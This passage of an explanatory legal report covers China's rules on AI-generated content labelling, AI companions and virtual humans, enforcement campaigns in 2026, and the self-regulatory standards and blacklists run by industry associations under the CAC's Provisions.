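2. **Get consent for any real face or voice.** Article 14 of the 2023 provisions makes the tool's provider remind users to tell the person concerned and obtain "separate consent", meaning consent to this particular use. A general release form signed for a photo shoot is a poor substitute. The Civil Code protects voices in much the same way as faces.
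3. **Do not invent news.** Article 6 of the 2023 provisions bans users from making or spreading fake news with these tools. Anyone who reposts news made with them must take it from an outlet on the official list of news sources.
4. **Leave the tool's labels in place.** Providers must add visible labels to many kinds of output and hidden ones to the file's data. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide them, and the 2025 measures also ban supplying tools for the purpose. A user may ask a provider for a version without the visible label, but then takes on responsibility for labelling it.
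5. **Declare the content when uploading it.** Article 10 of the 2025 measures requires users to declare AI-made content and to use the platform's labelling function. A hashtag alone does not meet the second requirement.
6. **Check whether another label applies.** Platforms also ask for labels on staged stories and on the sources of current-affairs posts. An AI-made drama about a poor delivery rider may need both an AI label and a fiction label.

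The duty to declare applies even to harmless content, however little of it was made with AI. Read literally, it covers a short AI-written caption, although the 2026 campaigns focused on content that misled people.

Platforms also check posts themselves, so a post may be labeled even if the user doesn't declare that it is AI-generated. Under the 2025 measures, platforms mark a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata shows it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they detect other traces.

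Penalties for users are limited. Article 22 of the 2023 provisions directs officials to punish providers and their technical suppliers under other laws. It covers users only through a clause that lets the police act where conduct breaches public security law or amounts to a crime. Someone who forgets to label a harmless clip should expect a correction or an account restriction rather than detention.

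### AI companions and virtual humans

Interim measures on human-like AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

Article 7 of the December 2025 draft from 国家互联网信息办公室 listed banned activities for those "providing and using" the services, including generating obscene or defamatory content. The final list, as 国家互联网信息办公室 presents it, applies only to those who provide them. A user who has a companion bot write an insulting poem about a neighbour and keeps it private therefore does not breach that list. If the user posts the poem, Articles 6 and 21 of the Provisions apply, as does the duty to declare AI-made content.

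The measures still affect users. Providers must send a reminder to people who chat for more than two hours without a break. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 12, which covers agreements with users, as an identification requirement.

The rules on virtual humans would bind users more directly. The CAC published a 27-article draft on 3 April 2026, covering digital figures that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice, behaviour or personality. The draft would require "any organization or individual" to obtain separate consent before using someone's sensitive personal information to build such a figure, and to respect a later withdrawal of consent. Yu Xun, a law professor quoted in a report on the draft from the CAC, argued that users' duties need to be clearer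 because any ordinary user can now create and publish a virtual human.

Comments on the draft closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) then listed it as awaiting the results of the consultation. It does not appear to have been finalised by early December. Someone who builds a talking avatar of a former colleague can't rely on that delay, because the Civil Code already protects the colleague's name, image and reputation.

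### Four invented cases

Suppose a man clones a student's voice from a video, calls the student's mother through a messaging app and gets 50,000 yuan from her for an invented hospital bill. He breaches Article 23 because he used AI to commit fraud, which is a crime. The amount is above the 30,000-yuan threshold at which telecom fraud normally brings three to ten years in prison. Article 23 does not add to that penalty, and labelling the voice as AI-generated would make no sense here. If he had called over an ordinary phone line, it would be harder to describe him as a user of an online content service, but the crime would be the same.

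If a comedian puts a film star's face on a clumsy dancer and labels the clip as AI-made, the label meets the 2025 measures and makes deception unlikely, but it doesn't replace the star's consent. Article 1019 of the Civil Code bans making or publishing a person's likeness without consent, with exceptions that don't expressly cover parody. A court might still allow a mild joke that serves a public interest. If it doesn't, the clip breaches the Civil Code and, on a literal reading, Article 23 of the Provisions too.

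A complaint or a lawsuit is more likely than a fine, since the Civil Code doesn't give officials the power to impose fines. Platforms may act sooner. In November 2026, a CAC notice carried by 央视新闻 listed an account that had used AI to show a celebrity in vulgar dances and intimate scenes to attract followers and make money. The notice did not mention whether the account had labelled the AI content.

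If a user posts an unlabelled clip of a generated newsreader reporting an invented bridge collapse in a real city, the clip breaches both the ban on fake news and the duty to declare. Adding a label would fix only the second breach. Article 23 applies if the user also breaks a law, for example by deliberately spreading a rumour that disturbs public order. Spreading false news of a disaster can be a crime if it seriously disrupts public order.

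If the bridge did collapse and the script is accurate, the user has still failed to declare the AI newsreader and may have broken the restrictions on reposting news. But failing to declare it does not by itself breach Article 23, because the duty to declare comes from a document that ranks below an administrative regulation. The State Council could change this by putting the duty into one of its own regulations, without amending the Provisions.

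A student uses an app to put a classmate's face on a pornographic image and sends it to a group of 40 people. This sexual deepfake is the clearest breach of Article 23 among the posts. It violates the classmate's rights over her likeness and reputation. If the image is legally obscene, the student can also be detained for ten to fifteen days for sending it, or for up to five days in a less serious case. Labelling it "AI-generated" would not help the student, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the image is real.

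The 2023 guidance on online violence calls for heavier punishment of those who use deep synthesis to publish illegal information contrary to public morals, and of those who invent sexual stories about their victims. Article 23 does not provide for heavier punishment based on the technology used.

### Enforcement in 2026

The year's largest account figure, 98,000 removed, is easy to misread. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident entry whose summary is marked "AI generated", attributes all of the removals to AI content without proper labels. But the headline of the CAC's own notice of 3 May, in a listing under 国家互联网信息办公室, refers to accounts that failed to label the *sources* of their information.

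MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) describes three failures cited in that notice: missing AI labels, missing sources for current affairs and missing labels on fictional or dramatized content. Neither the headline nor MLex's summary breaks down the total by failure, so AI cases could be anywhere from a small share to a large majority. The Chinese headline also uses a general word for taking action against an account, which can mean much less than closing it, so "removed" is too strong.

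TechNode (2026) reported that 13,421 accounts were penalized over unlabeled AI content during a campaign in February. Those cases included invented incidents and impersonation, so a missing label was often not the only problem.

Two actions in July had little to do with AI. One dealt with staged short videos, such as one of a poor father delivering takeaways with his baby, according to a CAC notice reposted by Webull. The other, announced by 国家互联网信息办公室, concerned news posts with no source or a useless one, such as "foreign media reports". OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a much broader campaign, reported in September, against misinformation, violent material, impersonation and content that endangers minors.

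| Reported in 2026 | Target | Accounts | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI content without labels | 13,421 | Over 543,000 items removed | TechNode |
| 3 May | Missing source, AI or fiction labels | Over 98,000 | No figure in the headline | 国家互联网信息办公室 |
| July | Short videos without proper labels, mostly staged stories in the published cases | Over 21,000 | Over 241,000 videos removed; 1.275 million labels added or corrected | Webull |
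| 27 July | Current-affairs posts without proper sources | 3,704 | Over 48,000 labels corrected | 国家互联网信息办公室 |
| September | Harmful AI content of many kinds | 49,000 | Over 5.6 million posts and 2,400 apps | OECD |
| 6 November | AI impersonation of public figures | 3,961 | Over 47,000 items removed | 央视新闻 |

The campaigns may overlap, so adding up the rows could count some accounts twice. The November cases included cloned celebrity voices used to sell goods and an invented story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. The November notice does not mention Article 23 or any fine. It reports that the accounts were dealt with "according to law and agreement", which is the wording of Article 34.

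## What industry organizations are asked to do

Chapter V of the Provisions has four articles on industry organizations, none of which imposes a binding duty. In the Chinese text from 国家互联网信息办公室, all four begin with the verb 鼓励 ("encourage"), which Hao translates as "shall be encouraged" in Articles 26 and 27 and "are encouraged" in Articles 28 and 29.

### Four articles and no penalty

Article 26 encourages associations to guide their members to promote official themes and "positive energy" (the party's term for uplifting content that serves its goals), oppose illegal information and resist undesirable information. Article 27 covers industry standards, a self-regulation pact and detailed standards for reviewing content. Article 28 adds training for members and their staff, and public education. Article 29 encourages associations to promote trustworthiness ratings, and to reward or punish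 members as their own charters provide.

An association that does none of this breaks no rule, because Articles 34 to 38 list breaches by article number and omit Articles 26 to 29. The blacklist in Article 39 covers only platforms, producers and users. An association's own conduct online can still bring it under the other chapters. For example, if it publishes a defamatory article on its public account, it is a content producer and Article 6 applies.

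The market regulator's 2024 rules on online unfair competition use a stronger verb. Under Article 5, industry organizations "shall" (应当) strengthen self-discipline and guide their members to compete lawfully. But the penalties in Articles 32 to 39 apply to businesses and platform operators, so an association that does neither breaches its duty without risking a fine under those rules.

### The short-video rules

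The China Netcasting Services Association was already doing the work described in Article 27 eleven months before the CAC signed the Provisions. On 9 January 2019, it published management rules for short-video platforms and detailed standards for reviewing content. Article 27 uses the same Chinese phrase for review standards as the title of the second document, so the CAC was probably endorsing an existing practice.

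The review standards contain 100 items in 21 categories, ranging from attacks on the political system to the defeatist humour known as "sang culture". The South China Morning Post's *China orders short video apps to censor all content, including user comments* described them as 100 categories introduced by "Chinese authorities", but an association wrote them.

The platform rules are more demanding in practice. Wu Danjun, a lawyer at the firm Guantao, explains them in *“最严”短视频审查新规*. Platforms must review every video before it goes online, including its title, description and comments. They must employ at least one reviewer for every thousand new videos a day, so an app that publishes two million a day would need 2,000 reviewers. They must also list accounts that upload violating content three or more times in a week, or seriously illegal content once. Platforms share these lists and bar the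 people on them from opening new upload accounts for a set period.

Wu Danjun argues that none of this has the force of law, because the association's power comes from an agreement among its members. The association can criticize, publicly name or expel a member, and it reports suspected illegality to the authorities. People who upload videos are not members, so for them the rules are only guidance. That is legally correct but understates the effect on uploaders, because someone whom one app puts on the shared list can lose access to the other apps without having agreed to the association's rules.

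A platform outside the association gains little by ignoring the rules, because inspectors for Beijing's broadcasting bureau also check that video services review programmes before publication, including users' uploads and the comments on them. If a service's review system is incomplete, the inspectors order the service to correct it by a deadline.

The association revised the review standards on 15 December 2021, keeping the 21 categories and 100 items. China Media Project's *A Short Take on China's Short Video Rules* (2021) identifies several additions, including bans on "historical nihilism" (views of history that the party considers wrong) and on displays of extreme fan culture. Another new item bans content that goes against the party's resolution on its history, which the Central Committee had adopted a month earlier.

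The most widely reported item prohibited re-editing television dramas without permission. The 2019 platform rules already barred unauthorized editing, and an association's standard can't settle a copyright claim. The headline *Chinese Short Video Platforms Get Reminder Not to Edit Films, TV Shows* (Zhang, 2021) was therefore more accurate in calling the item a "reminder" than *Short video creators banned from copying TV dramas without permission* (Lee, 2021), which said it gave "legal backing" to streaming services such as Tencent Video and iQiyi.

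According to the association, the standards had by then become a basic document for content review at the main platforms. More recently, the CAC has written such detailed rules itself. In December 2025 it listed 13 kinds of prohibited behaviour for influencers, which platforms must reflect in their user agreements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued Notice on Regulating the Behaviour of Internet Celebrity Accounts* (2025). In 2026 it told platforms to offer six mandatory labels for short videos and to require labelling before posting, according to China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos*.

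### The blacklist of live streamers

The China Association of Performing Arts runs the best-known system of the kind of punishments Article 29 describes. Its live-streaming branch dates from 2017 and began compiling blacklists in 2018, according to KrASIA's *China bans 40 more livestreamers for illegal activities in latest crackdown*. Platforms report streamers to the branch, which reviews the reports and publishes the names of those it blacklists. Xinhua's *China's national society for performing arts regulates livestreaming* (2019) reports that blacklisted streamers are barred from registering or performing on streaming platforms for up to five years.

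The branch had listed 122 people by August 2019 and 446 by November 2021, when it published its ninth list. 中国演出行业协会's *中国网络表演（直播）行业发展报告 2021-2022* (2022), the association's own industry report, says that all members jointly boycott and discipline the people listed. The branch follows rules for warning streamers and allowing them to return.

The association's grounds for blacklisting streamers go well beyond illegal content. Shen reports in *Wacky live streaming stunts are getting users blacklisted in China* that they include vulgarity and malicious hype. The August 2019 list included a streamer called Your Highness Qiaobiluo, who had used filters to look like a young woman and then showed her real, middle-aged face during a broadcast. Using a beauty filter hardly breaches Article 6, and a publicity stunt would at most be undesirable information under Article 7, for which the Provisions name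 no sanction against a producer. The association banned her from streaming for five years.

In November 2021 the branch listed 85 streamers and, for the first time, three entertainers. The three were Kris Wu, a pop star whom police had detained on rape allegations; Zheng Shuang, an actress whom the authorities had fined for tax evasion; and Zhang Zhehan, an actor who had posed for photographs at Japan's Yasukuni Shrine, which honours the country's war dead, including convicted war criminals. *China celebrities Zheng Shuang, Kris Wu Yifan and Zhang Zhehan* (Zhang) reports that the association's grounds included "creating a negative social impact", so it could list Zhang Zhehan without showing that he had committed an offence. *Entertainers blacklisted from industry for misconduct* (Wang and Chen) calls the list a "long-term warning list", so the earlier five-year maximum may not apply to it.

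The association also has rules for performers in general. The February 2021 rules list 15 kinds of banned conduct, allow a permanent boycott and set out a procedure for returning to work, China Daily reported.

A blacklisted streamer has no official penalty to appeal, because an association made the decision. The streamer can use the association's own procedure for returning, or perhaps bring a civil claim for damage to reputation. The streamer could also argue that the ban violates the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids trade associations from organizing anticompetitive agreements, including joint boycotts by competitors, and sets fines of up to 3 million yuan. But that law is aimed at commercial boycotts, and officials are unlikely to use it against a ban they support.

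### Rewards, training and newer standards

Associations also recognize content producers. In 2025 the China Federation of Internet Societies named 276 "quality" live-stream channels at a forum it hosted with a CAC bureau and the city of Hefei. The federation aims to recognize 6,000 between 2024 and 2026, according to Xu Jiawei's *中网联发布第三批优质直播间* (2025).

Article 28 focuses on training. The China Association of Performing Arts (中国演出行业协会) describes training courses for streamers that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, ran with the Communication University of China's training school. The association and local governments guided the courses, held in cities including Mudanjiang and Haikou.

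Some newer standards are much narrower than the short-video rules. In November 2025, for example, the Zhejiang Pharmaceutical Association published one for short videos that explain health science. Such association standards are voluntary, but members can agree to apply them, so a hospital that makes these videos should check its membership terms and contracts before treating the standard as optional.

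### The state's blacklist

An association's power to punish comes from its charter, but Article 39 concerns punishment by the state. It directs the CAC to work with other departments on "joint punishment" for serious dishonesty, in which several agencies act against the same person or company. The agencies can restrict an offender from providing online information services, limit their online behaviour or ban them from the industry, even if the offender doesn't belong to an association.

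Article 39 does not include criteria for listing, a time limit or a way to object. The CAC had proposed all three on 22 July 2019 in draft rules translated in DigiChina's *Management Rules for Credit Information of Gravely Untrustworthy Subjects* (2019).

| | Performing arts association's lists | CAC's July 2019 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The live-streaming branch, after reports from platforms | The CAC or a provincial internet office |
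| Grounds | Illegal conduct or a "negative social impact" | A closed website or lost licence; refusal to carry out a lesser penalty; seriously harmful posts that violate social morals, business ethics or good faith; other serious breaches |
| Who enforces the ban | Member companies | The CAC and other state agencies |
| Length | Up to five years on the earlier lists | Usually three years, with a possible extension of one to three years |
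| Way off the list | The association's procedure for a return | A successful objection, or early removal after correcting the conduct |

The ground for listing someone over harmful posts was the broadest, because it required no earlier penalty and also covered people who deliberately supplied technical help. The draft exempted minors, but anyone else on the list could expect the authorities to publish their name and part of their identity number. The draft also encouraged trade associations to help the CAC collect information on serious dishonesty, so an association's file on a streamer could have helped put that streamer on the state list.

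Walsh (2019) wrote in *China Considers Blacklist for Online Rumormongers* that people on the blacklist would generally face restrictions on "using the web" for three years. The draft refers only to limits on online behaviour and does not define them, so they could mean a ban on posting rather than on going online at all.

The CAC left the draft's effective date blank and does not appear to have adopted it. Five months later it put the same three sanctions into Article 39, almost word for word, but left out the safeguards. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office said that the criteria for a nationwide list of this kind must be in a law, a regulation or a central policy document, or, temporarily, in a departmental rule, so a draft is not enough. Anyone notified of a listing under Article 39 therefore has reason to ask which published document sets the criteria, and cannot count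 on the draft's three-year limit.

### Collaborative governance or the "mass line"?

When the CAC released the draft Provisions in September 2019, a commentary on China Youth Daily's news app praised them as "collaborative governance" and argued that running the internet should no longer be a contest between the market and the government. Guo Dong, a media scholar at Shaanxi Normal University, had made a similar case for the short-video rules that January. He argued in Han Dandong's *网络短视频管理新规发布 行业或将面临重新调整* (2019) that government departments could not manage short video alone and needed "soft law" from associations and platforms alongside the state's "hard law". As recently as December 2025, Shanghai's market regulator proposed a "collaborative governance" system for platform advertising, with industry self-discipline as one of its tools.

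David Bandurski of China Media Project sees this wide participation as a revival of the "mass line", the Maoist practice of enlisting ordinary people in the party's work. He also links it to the "Fengqiao experience", named after a town in Zhejiang where, in the 1960s, residents policed people whom the party called class enemies. Article 20, which invites users to report content, fits this reading well.

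Both accounts accept that many groups take part, but they disagree about who sets the aims. The two associations appear to have little independence. The national broadcasting regulator governs the netcasting association, according to TechNode's *China's strict short video policy* (2019), and Shen writes that the culture ministry runs the performing arts association. Wu Danjun describes trade associations as self-governing bodies outside the government. That may be true of their legal form, but the netcasting association's members include state media, and its charter commits it to "upholding socialist core values".

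Regulators also give associations instructions. In a September 2021 notice, the broadcasting regulator said that associations in its field "must" improve their standards and pacts and carry out "moral appraisal" (translated in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Further Strengthening Management over Cultural and Artistic Programs*). The following month, Beijing's culture bureau addressed a notice on performers' conduct to local associations as well as its own offices. Associations may therefore have little real choice about writing standards, even though the Provisions only encourage them to do so.

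Neither association appears to have publicly opposed its regulator. When the broadcasting regulator announced the 2021 short-video standards on social media, one user wrote that the word "association" now made them think of selling dog meat under a goat's head, a Chinese idiom for false labelling.

The best evidence for collaboration comes from commercial matters. Lee reported that in 2021 more than 70 film and television institutions and 500 actors called on short-video apps to stop spreading pirated clips. That December's revision repeated the ban they wanted. Platforms also supply names for the streamer blacklist. Companies can evidently influence the rules when their interests match the regulator's, but no case has come to light of members softening a political item.

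Bandurski's reading fits the associations better, although "mass line" is an awkward term for bodies made up mostly of companies and broadcasters. Their work is closer to delegated regulation. The party and the state set the political limits, and the associations turn them into checklists, staffing ratios and career bans. Officials would need a legal basis to impose these measures themselves.
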